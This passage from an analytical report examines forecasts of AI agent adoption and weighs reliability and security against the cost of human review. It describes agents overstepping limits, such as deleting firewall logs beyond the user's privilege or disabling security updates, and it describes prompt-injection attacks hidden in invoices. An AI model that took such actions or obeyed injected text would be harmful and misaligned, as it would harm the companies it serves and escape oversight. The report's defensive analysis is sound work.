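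Their statistical analysis is more useful to a forecaster. When the data cover only the beginning or the end of the curve, the estimates of *α* and *β* become correlated, and a wide range of pairs fits about equally well. They recommend collecting data both early and late in the curve, which is sound advice, but nobody forecasting agents in 2026 can collect the late data.

Nothing in the model represents security, and *R*, as an average over ordinary tasks, takes no account of attackers.

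### Analysts' predictions

Gartner (2025), a research and advisory company, predicted in August that 40% of enterprise applications (the software that companies run on) would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. Later in the press release, Gartner gives the figure as "up to 40%", which would also be correct if the share were only 10%. Gartner does not explain in the release how it arrived at the number or which applications it counts. It distinguishes agents from assistants that depend on human input, and calls the confusion of the two "agentwashing".

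The unit used in an adoption forecast matters more than the percentage. As the wholesaler's software update showed, a company can acquire an agent without deciding to. If each application independently has a 40% chance of including an agent, a company that runs ten applications is 99% likely to have at least one. Gartner's forecast could come true even if every company with an agent still approves each payment by hand.

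According to the press release, software executives have three to six months to set a strategy for agents or risk falling behind. Vendors who take that advice will add agents to their products and help make the forecast come true. The release does not make the 40% forecast conditional on reliability or security, though it predicts that by 2029 at least half of knowledge workers will learn to work with, govern or create agents.

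In May 2026, Gartner (2026) forecast spending on AI agent software of $206.5 billion in 2026 and $376.3 billion in 2027, up from $86.4 billion in 2025. Growth of 139% followed by 82% looks like the middle of an S-curve, and a logistic curve through the three figures levels off at about $620 billion a year. Raising the 2027 figure by 10% moves that ceiling to about $950 billion, and lowering it by 10% moves it to about $450 billion. Gartner publishes no ceiling, and this sensitivity suggests that three years of figures, two of them forecasts, are too few to infer one.

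The definition of agent software is also unclear. In the 2025 press release, agentic AI made up 2% of that year's revenue from enterprise application software. If the $86.4 billion were that 2%, the whole market would have been worth $4.3 trillion. Yet the same release's best case for 2035 has agentic AI bringing in more than $450 billion, or about 30% of revenue, which implies a market of roughly $1.5 trillion. The two forecasts must cover different things. Neither separates agents by autonomy level, and a company may well pay the same for an agent whether or not a clerk approves its work.

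### What executives expect

Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries. 74% expected their companies to use agents at least "moderately" by 2027, which could mean just a few agents drafting emails. Only 23% chose "extensively", and 5% expected agents to become a core part of the business. Deloitte's wording leaves it unclear whether the last two figures are shares of all respondents or of the 74%.

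All the respondents were directly involved in their organisations' AI programmes, so they probably knew more about the plans than their colleagues did and were keener on them. Each presumably had some view of how reliable agents would be by 2027 and whether the company could secure them, but the 74% figure combines those views and doesn't show what they were. Most respondents expected to use agents even though only about a fifth reported mature governance for them. The figure doesn't show whether they expected to fix this in time or thought it unnecessary.

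### Scenarios and expert panels

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research and builds superhuman AI by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, drawing on trend extrapolations, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. At publication they considered 2027 the single most likely year, and they later added a note that their median dates were somewhat later.

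In the scenario, reliability affects how much people let agents do. Agents in mid-2025 bungle tasks, though many companies find ways to fit them into their work. At first, most people refuse to let an agent buy things without oversight, but automatic approval of small purchases becomes normal over the next few years as people come to trust agents. In late 2026, people who can manage and check teams of AIs do very well, while the US Department of Defense integrates AI slowly because of its bureaucracy. In July 2027, OpenBrain releases a cheap AI remote worker that is better than OpenBrain's typical employee, and business is better than ever for consultants who can integrate AI into companies.

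Security in the scenario mostly means stopping China from stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The scenario covers OpenBrain's defences at length but barely mentions its customers' defences. This omission matters less than it might seem, because OpenBrain's own use of its best models, which it keeps in-house for AI research, drives most of the events. If a customer such as a wholesaler weren't ready for agents, OpenBrain would lose some sales, but its research would hardly slow.

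These forecasts have since moved in both directions. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the forecasters now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s. By April, Kokotajlo's own median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The latest revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. At that point, an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

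The main reason for the change was METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, published in the autumn. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had given less than a 4% chance of so much AI-driven acceleration by November. The forecasters then tried several methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027. Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. Restricting the older model to runs that matched METR's figures gave February 2027.

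All of these dates are about capability. None of the methods includes customers' decisions to adopt, and AI may be able to automate white-collar work before any particular office uses it to do so. The November forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), was conditional on developers going as fast as technically feasible. So the forecasters do not treat the outcome as inevitable, and in the same post they call for a pause, or at least a substantially slower pace.

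Expert panels pool numerical forecasts from many people instead of relying on one team's scenario. In the AI 2025 forecasting survey, respondents predicted that AI would score 88% on a well-known set of software-repair tasks by the end of the year, and the best model scored 81%. But *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that respondents underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Customers were spending more than the panel expected on models that were less capable than it expected. This casts doubt on the assumption that buyers will wait for better technology, though revenue doesn't measure how much autonomy those buyers allowed.

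Narayanan and Kapoor object more generally that panels tend to be asked narrow questions, because a forecasting question needs a clear answer. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, for example, defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam results in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave a 95% chance of parity by 2040, which implies little about whether AI will replace professional workers. A panel on agents could avoid this problem by asking about a specific permission, such as what share of large firms let software pay suppliers without a human check.

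### The case for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades, even if models keep improving quickly. One reason is that organizations are cautious where mistakes could do serious harm. Of about 50 uses of software they compiled that predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime, most relied on decades-old statistical methods. More complex models are harder to test. A sepsis detection tool sold by the medical software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

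Another limit is how much an AI system can safely practice. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers could safely expand real-world driving only a little at a time. An agent that pays invoices is somewhere in between, since its mistakes are less harmful than car crashes, but companies still don't want it to learn by paying the wrong suppliers.

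Organisations also change slowly. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners had redesigned buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to need similar reorganisation for AI, partly because much of what their staff know is not written down.

Narayanan and Kapoor take reliability more seriously than the other forecasters do. They treat security only as part of a general caution about safety, and don't consider whether a company willing to use agents has the controls to contain them. Their forecast is also hard to score, because they attach no probabilities to their predictions and "decades" refers to economic effects. Agents could be common in 2028 without proving them wrong, as long as the economic effects were small. The forecast is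 partly a recommendation, since they argue that governments must regulate AI where mistakes have serious consequences. If governments don't, one of the limits on adoption is weaker.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, accepts that there is a gap between capability and reliability and that safety-critical fields adopt slowly. But it argues that even if impacts arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. This is a fair point about S-curves too, because a slow start is compatible with almost any rate of growth in the middle of the curve.

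Scott Alexander, one of the *AI 2027* team, has also replied. Narayanan and Kapoor say he thinks the disagreement depends on recursive self-improvement. They think bottlenecks outside AI systems would remain however much those systems improved themselves. They had thought AI developers were nowhere close to self-improvement, but METR's findings at Anthropic have made that judgement out of date. They also conceded that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happened.

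The main question is how much of the slow work a very capable AI could do itself. It could probably write a company's access rules, connect its old software and test the result, all of which now take people months, but it could not make an auditor accept the result or a legislature change the law. Faster models should therefore shorten some of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe and leave others largely unchanged.

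### Forecasts that have come due

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. They also judged that *AI 2027* was correct to predict that agents for everyday computer tasks would struggle to get widespread use. As in the panel survey, technical progress was slower than predicted, while sales were ahead of the forecast.

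American businesses' forecasts of their own AI use have a longer record. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that 17% to 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and that 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. Highfill and Samuels's *AI Expectations and Outcomes* compared such expectations with actual use six months later. On average the two were within 2 percentage points of each other, but the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* notes that accuracy varied greatly between industries. Firms at first overestimated their future use, then underestimated it, and their recent forecasts have been about right.

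TechInformed gives an early and a recent example of how businesses' expectations compared with their actual use of AI. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

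That is accurate, but the task was fairly easy. About 18% of firms already used AI around the end of 2025, so a forecast of no change would have missed by only about three points. An average error of two points was also larger relative to adoption when fewer firms used AI. At the beginning of 2025, only around 9% of firms planned to use it within six months, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The Census Bureau has since broadened its question, so the 9% and the 21% aren't directly comparable. None of this shows that executives can predict their use of agents a year or more ahead, which is what Deloitte asked them to do.

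AI use also varies widely around the official average, by industry and firm size. Firms in the information and finance sectors use AI more than other firms, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Census data to August, charted in *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, put use at roughly a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest. Surveys of executives produce much higher numbers. In a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, run by central banks and a university from November 2025 to January 2026, 69% of businesses reported using AI, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

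These counts cannot show whether Gartner was right about agents, because they measure firms that use any AI, while Gartner's forecast is about applications that include an agent. That forecast comes due at the end of December 2026. Neither figure measures how many agents act alone. The forecasts also differ in their assumptions about reliability and the security of adopting companies.

| Forecast | What it predicts | Method | Assumption about reliability | Assumption about adopters' security |
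|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, applications | 40% of enterprise applications include task-specific agents by the end of 2026 | Not stated | No condition stated | No condition stated |
| Gartner, spending | $206.5 billion on agent software in 2026 and $376.3 billion in 2027 | Not stated | No condition stated | No condition stated |
| Deloitte | 74% of leaders expect at least moderate use of agents by 2027 | Survey of people who work on AI programmes | Left to each respondent | Left to each respondent |
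| U.S. Census Bureau | 20–23% of firms expect to use some kind of AI within six months | National survey of firms | Left to each respondent | Left to each respondent |
| Alpay and Alpay | The shape of an adoption curve, without dates | Formula | Sets both the ceiling and the speed | Absent |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | A cheap AI remote worker on sale in July 2027 | Scenario | Improves quickly, and trust follows | Barely considered; the concern is theft from developers |
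| Lifland and colleagues | A superhuman AI researcher, probably in 2027 | Trend extrapolation and a model of AI progress | Part of capability | Absent, since the forecast stops before adoption |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Economic effects over decades | Comparison with earlier technologies | A major brake, above all where mistakes are costly | Part of general caution about safety |

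## How much unreliability adopters accept

Widespread use of unreliable agents is weak evidence that adopters ignore reliability. A company that uses an unreliable agent may be reckless, or it may have worked out that the agent's mistakes cost less than checking for them, which is true for some tasks even when the agent makes many mistakes. Better evidence would be companies removing checks that were worth keeping.

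### When checking stops paying

For the wholesaler's clerk, the value of a check depended on the chance that it catches an error. That chance combines how often the agent fails with how many of its failures the reviewer notices. Let *p* be the agent's success rate and *d* the share of failures that review catches. With *L* again the loss per failure and *c* the cost of one check, removing review pays when:

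*c* > (1 − *p*) × *d* × *L*

Suppose a check costs $5, the reviewer catches 80% of failures, and each failure costs $200. The check prevents an average of $160 in losses per failure, so it costs more than it saves if the agent fails on fewer than 5/160, or about 3.1%, of tasks. If the agent fails 1% of the time, a check saves $1.60 on average and costs $5, so the company should let the agent work alone.

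If each task also carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $100,000 security breach, perhaps through prompt injection, the expected loss per task rises by $10. If the reviewer catches 80% of these breaches too, the check is worth $1.60 + $8 = $9.60, and the company should keep it. Breaches account for five-sixths of that value, even though they are a hundred times rarer than ordinary failures in this example.

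A company can't easily tell whether it faces a risk like this. With these numbers, review saves money if breaches happen more often than about once in 23,500 tasks. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower, the company would need to see about 70,000 consecutive tasks without a breach. At 100 invoices per working day, that would take nearly three years, and an attacker who found a new weakness could invalidate the result at any time.

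Many adopters don't know how often their agents fail in ordinary use. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey in which 62% of IT professionals used agents to diagnose outages, but 56% could not measure the quality of the output.

### How much reviewers catch

The assumption that a reviewer catches 80% of failures may be too high. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which asked their permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. A separate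 classifier that automatically judges each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so professionals guarding a live database would presumably do better. Anthropic has a commercial interest in customers letting its agents run longer, but its figures for real users also suggest that much of the review is shallow. Users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they seem to review more carefully when they have a whole proposal to consider. A company may be able to raise *d* by asking its reviewers fewer and better questions.

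Reviewers may also defer to the agent on matters of judgement. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. In 86% of cases, they chose the option that the agent had been randomly assigned to favour. Such choices often have more than one reasonable answer, so the analysts were not necessarily wrong. But a reviewer who usually adopts the agent's preference is a poor safeguard when it is mistaken.

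If the reviewer still catches 80% of ordinary failures but only 13.6% of breaches, the check saves $1.60 + $1.36 = $2.96 per task, which is less than it costs, so the company should stop paying for it. An automated check that caught 89% of breaches would save $8.90 per task and might cost a few cents. The agent would then act without human approval because reviewers miss too many breaches, even if it were no more reliable than before.

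The formula only compares reviewing an agent's work with not reviewing it. Without review, this agent causes an expected $12 of losses per task. If it saves the company only $10 of labour per task, the company should not use it at all.

### How reliable agents are

Rabanser and colleagues ran their reliability tests on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released over about two years. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

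Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. Rabanser and colleagues then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made the agent's tools fail 20% of the time. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was in its answer. They used the results to calculate twelve measures of their four dimensions and an overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability.

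In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, average accuracy across the two benchmarks ranges from 16.7% for the worst agent to 80.0% for the best, while overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. This comparison somewhat exaggerates how far reliability lags behind accuracy. The least accurate agent scores 0.92 for robustness because that measure compares its performance under stress with its normal performance, which was already very poor. It also gets credit for consistency when it fails the same task every time. Because even weak agents can score well on these measures, the overall score has little room to rise.

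An agent that succeeded on only 27.6% of tasks was almost as consistent (0.76) as the most accurate agent (0.77). Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task and doesn't always choose the same one. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but rewording a request noticeably changed some agents' results.

Predictability improved more, but only partly. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence is closer to their average success rate. They are not consistently better at discrimination, which is telling the tasks they got right from the ones they got wrong. Rabanser and colleagues measure discrimination by pairing each success with each failure and counting how often the agent was more confident about the success. The most accurate agent scored 54%, little better than guessing,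 and the best score for any agent was 75%.

Discrimination matters because it would let a company check only the doubtful cases. Suppose an agent fails on 5% of tasks, with the same $5 check and $200 loss as before and no breaches. If the 20% of tasks it is least confident about contain 70% of its failures, the company can check only those, because the agent fails on just 1.9% of the rest, which is below the 3.1% threshold. If the agent's confidence is uninformative, every task has the same 5% chance of failure, and the company has to check them all. A company could therefore have good reason to give two equally accurate agents very different levels of autonomy.

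The final version of the paper added newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The newer models were noticeably more accurate than earlier ones but only slightly more reliable on τ-bench, and on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Reliability depends heavily on the type of work. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency score of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other. These results don't cover the stronger models Anthropic has since released, such as Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, so the gap between accuracy and reliability may have narrowed.

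The researchers also corrected two problems. Their original formula gave a consistency score of zero to any task with mixed results, even four successes out of five, which made agents look less consistent than they were. Agents could also reach GAIA's answers during the test, in some cases by going straight to an online copy. The main finding held after both corrections.

Higher accuracy makes agents more consistent, but it may not be enough to make them reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but say current agents are far from that point. An agent with a 99% chance of success on every task would already score 0.96 for outcome consistency. It could still have the 1-in-10,000 breach that determined the result of the calculation above, and running 26 customer service tasks five times each is very unlikely to reveal it.

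The safety results are more encouraging. The least accurate agent followed all its rules on 67% of tasks, and the most accurate did so on 99%. Another AI model judged whether an agent had broken a rule, so these figures contain some error. On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is a problem for anyone who wants an agent to pay invoices.

### What companies say they allow

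Plumb reported that the share of organisations allowing, or working towards, changes to live systems with automated tests as the only check fell from 75% to 56%. The figures come from surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat in July and August 2026. In August, 32% already allowed this for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24% were working on it. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

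The August survey had 140 respondents, 16% of whom worked at organisations without autonomous agents. The 56% is therefore based on about 118 people, and would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points even if the sample were random. It was not random, because respondents to both surveys were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. The two surveys had separate groups of respondents.

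Plumb reports only one change in the mix of respondents, and it cannot explain the fall. People with the final say on buying AI rose from 44% of respondents in July to 53% in August. They were more willing than others to do without human approval, so this increase should have raised the overall figure by about two points. Even among these buyers, the proportion willing to do so fell from 88% to 61%.

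*Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* reports a share of 66% from an earlier survey in the series, though that figure may cover all respondents instead of only those with agents. If the figures are comparable, the share went from 66% to 75% to 56% within months, so there is no trend to base a forecast on.

In the same earlier survey, only 5% of respondents fully trusted the automated tests that would decide what to release. VentureBeat treats the gap between the 66% and the 5% as dangerous. Some of it probably is, but full trust is a high standard. A company can sensibly let an agent correct a typo on a web page after a test it only half trusts, because a bad correction would do almost no harm.

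In August, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents before release had seen at least one agent or AI feature pass and then cause a customer-facing failure in the previous 12 months. In an earlier survey reported by Machine Learning Times, half had seen such a failure. These high shares don't necessarily mean that each agent or feature is likely to fail, because large adopters release many of them. A company that releases 20 features, each with a 5% chance of failing a customer, has a 64% chance of at least one such failure.

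It is less clear that failures make companies more careful. According to VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, organisations that had experienced problems because of a bad test were the most likely to remove people from the process in July. Companies that use agents most would have both more failures and more interest in automation, so this doesn't necessarily show that adopters ignore reliability. Full trust in automated tests also nearly tripled between June and July, mainly among organisations that had not yet had a customer-facing failure. These organisations may trust the tests only because they have been lucky or are new to agents.

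The August fall is consistent with companies learning from failures, but Plumb notes that the data do not show what caused it. It was not a reaction to Amodei's call for a slowdown, which came later, in September.

### What users let agents do

Usage data avoid some of the problems with surveys. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined Claude Code sessions and almost a million tool calls (actions such as running code or sending a message) by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code, roughly the top one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stretch was about 45 seconds.

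New users let the agent run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops) compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session, which would make experience seem to produce trust.

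Some evidence fits the idea that people grant more autonomy as agents become more reliable. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The idea fits data on customers' agents less well. A person was involved in 87% of their simplest tool calls but only 67% of the most complex ones, where mistakes are presumably more likely. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps. In terms of the formula, complexity may increase the effort of checking faster than it increases the losses that checking prevents.

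Most of this activity was low-risk. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls, and only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. About 73% of calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude estimated these figures from limited context, and they cover one company's models. Counting tool calls also gives extra weight to programming, where a single job can involve hundreds of calls.

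Users have since moved further from approving each action. Anthropic reported in August that by June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. This is some of the best evidence for the claim that people adopt agents regardless of reliability, because permission requests annoy programmers, while their employers bear most of the loss from a deleted database.

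On 14 August Anthropic made automatic checking the default for new sessions on most of its plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Many customers will therefore give their agents more autonomy without deciding to. The new default may be an improvement for anyone who had been skipping the checks. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic checking. The company did not assign these sessions at random, so differences in the users or their work may explain part of the gap.

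These users seem to be moving in the opposite direction from VentureBeat's respondents, but the two groups are making different decisions. A programmer who lets an agent edit code for an hour can still read the result before anyone uses it. VentureBeat asked about changes that reach live systems without a person reviewing them. Some companies let agents run freely and then check the result. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight and has finished code ready for review in the morning. Adobe's engineers review the web pages their agents build and test.

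### Which mistakes are tolerable

Adopters mostly accept unreliability where mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice and undo. Fortune (2025) reported a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders in which 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised or non-core work. That survey is old for this subject, but more recent answers are similar. Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026) reported that 90% of respondents planned to pursue autonomous IT and 77% required human approval. Anthropic recommends automatic checks for most users, but even it advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

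Companies are likely to accept too much unreliability when someone else bears the losses. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay damages. Rulings like this give companies a reason to account for customers' losses, at least when customers are willing to sue over amounts as small as a discount.

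Unreliability limits the adoption of agents, but far more for some tasks than others. If checking a code change costs $5 and undoing a bad one costs $20, a reviewer who catches 80% of failures is worth paying only when the agent fails more than 31% of the time. For the wholesaler, a check costs €1.50 and a wrong payment costs €2,000, so the same reviewer is worth paying when the agent fails on more than about 0.09% of invoices, or one in 1,070.

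## What an organisation needs before it lets an agent act

An agent uses the same model to read an invoice and to decide what to do next, so a sentence hidden in the file, perhaps in white text on a white background, can steer the agent. This attack is called prompt injection. Ordinary accounting software isn't exposed to it in this way because it stores the invoice's text without treating it as instructions. Because an agent also holds credentials (passwords or their digital equivalents), prompt injection puts everything the agent can reach at risk.

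How much damage a hidden sentence can do depends on the tools the system has. In a chatbot with no tools, it produces a misleading paragraph. It can make an agent with access to a mailbox send confidential messages to a stranger, or one with access to a bank account pay the attacker. The victim may not have to do anything. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract data without the user clicking on anything.

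### Why training isn't enough

An older attack, SQL injection, looks similar but has a proper fix. The attacker types a database command into a box meant for, say, a name, and a badly written program runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the name to the database separately, so the database never runs the name as a command.

Language models can't reliably separate instructions from data, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025. A model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what should come next. Developers can label the data and train the model to ignore any instructions in it, but this only makes the model less likely to follow them. The NCSC therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that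 is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. The agency thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

Training still helps a great deal. OpenAI says it made GPT-5.6 highly resistant to attacks generated by GPT-Red, an automated attacker it built, by training the model on them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives August results in which the Sol version of the model failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, which arrive through the chat, and 3.77% of indirect attacks, which are hidden in material that an agent processes. In October OpenAI reported failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol, according to the scores Cross gives. If the tests are comparable, direct failures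 fell by four-fifths but indirect ones by only about a quarter. Indirect attacks are the main concern for a company whose agent reads invoices from strangers.

Attackers can also try more than once. With a 2.87% chance per attempt and independent attempts, an attacker would probably succeed within 24 tries. A test that Anthropic published in February 2026 suggests that real attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reported that attacks on a model without extra safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. Independent attempts would have been almost certain to succeed within 30, so some attacks presumably kept failing when repeated. With safeguards, the success rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%. Anthropic has released much stronger models since, so these rates are surely out of date, but a low success rate on single attempts still doesn't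 show how well an agent would resist an attacker who keeps trying.

In June, a researcher from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). In December, Mick McNeil, who runs the agent company Deliverance AI, said that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection" (Constantin, 2026, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*). Vendors rarely admit this about their own kind of product, though they also benefit when customers accept responsibility for failures.

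### Limiting what an agent can reach

Suppose an attacker sends the wholesaler 1,000 false invoices for €2,000 each, and 2.87% of them fool the agent. The wholesaler would lose about €57,400. With a model that is fooled half as often, it would lose half as much. If the payment system allowed transfers only to bank accounts already on file, it would lose nothing, because the payment system doesn't read invoices and so their text can't change the rule.

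This applies least privilege, the principle of giving a user or program only the access its task requires. It is more dependable than training because it works even when an attack on the model succeeds. The NCSC similarly recommends controlling which internal systems an AI component can reach and which actions it can trigger, according to SecurityBrief UK.

Least privilege limits the damage but doesn't eliminate it. An attacker who can't redirect a payment may still get the agent to pay a real supplier twice. The limits can also fail. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that even a tightly restricted agent may gain unintended access by exploiting a software flaw or finding a forgotten credential.

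### What the six agencies advise

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the guide that defined an agent at the start of this report, sorts the risks of agents into five categories. Six Five Eyes agencies, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, released it on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026).

Privilege risks come from giving an agent too much access. In the guide's example, a company reviewed its procurement agent's permissions only at launch, and an attacker who broke into a minor tool was able to change contracts. Narrower permissions would have prevented those changes, and a fresh check before each payment would have given the company more chances to notice the attack. Other agents had also come to trust the procurement agent's output, which they should have verified independently.

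Design and configuration risks come from how a company sets up an agent. In the guide's example, a customer support agent still relies on permissions it received at start-up. An attacker gets in through a third-party scheduling tool, then reaches the billing and refund agents because nothing separates the agents from one another.

Behaviour risks are cases where the agent does something its owner didn't want. For example, an employee asks a software update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the employee isn't in the privileged IT group. Even without an attacker, an agent told to keep a server running as much as possible might disable security updates to avoid restarts.

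Structural risks arise when agents depend on one another and a small error in one spreads to the rest. Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to a decision, such as approving a payment, and the scattered logs don't show which agent made the mistake.

An appendix lists what an organisation should have in place before it introduces agents. The design items include strong authentication, a sandbox (a sealed-off environment where the agent can do little harm), least privilege, and credentials that expire when the job ends. The development items include vetting outside components, working out how an attacker might get in, and regularly rehearsing the response to an incident. Security teams have recommended most of this for years, so a company with good security will already do much of it. It is much harder to meet the agencies' request that organisations use only components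 the owner "fully understands". Nobody fully understands a large language model, so a literal reading would rule out every agent, but the agencies presumably mean the software around the model.

In their guide, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They conclude that "until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature", organisations should expect agents to behave unexpectedly and put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

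Together, these passages explicitly make autonomy conditional on security readiness. An organisation should start with low-risk tasks, give the agent more freedom as controls are shown to work, and reduce that freedom after failures. A forecast based on this advice would make growth in autonomy depend on security readiness as well as capability.

The condition is difficult to apply, though. The agencies don't say how to recognise maturity, so a forecaster can't put a date on it. Standards and evaluation methods are mostly outside any one company's control, so a wholesaler could do everything on the list and still have to wait for them. The agencies also don't seem to expect full compliance. They recommend that several agents and a person jointly approve high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if everyone kept to low-risk tasks.

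The guide is not legally binding and creates no penalties. It describes itself as general material, not legal advice. It could still gain some force if customers write it into contracts or if a court uses it to judge whether a company was careful.

### Seven stages for the wholesaler

The agencies make dozens of recommendations, but seven stages cover most of what the wholesaler needs. The figures in the table are rough guesses, because the agencies don't give costs or timings or use the Knight Institute's five autonomy levels. They are based on one agent, fairly modern accounting software, and an engineer who costs €600 a day. Each level also requires all the stages above it in the table.

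| Stage | One-off cost | Time | Autonomy level it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | €3,000 | 2 weeks | 1, operator |
| Separate agent identity | €3,000 | 2 weeks | 2, collaborator |
| Least privilege | €9,000 | 6 weeks | None until logging is ready |
| Logging | €6,000 | 4 weeks | 3, consultant |
| Approval for irreversible acts | €3,000 | 2 weeks | 4, approver |
| Testing | €12,000 | 8 weeks | None until rollback is ready |
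| Rollback | €6,000 | 4 weeks | 5, observer, for low-risk tasks only |

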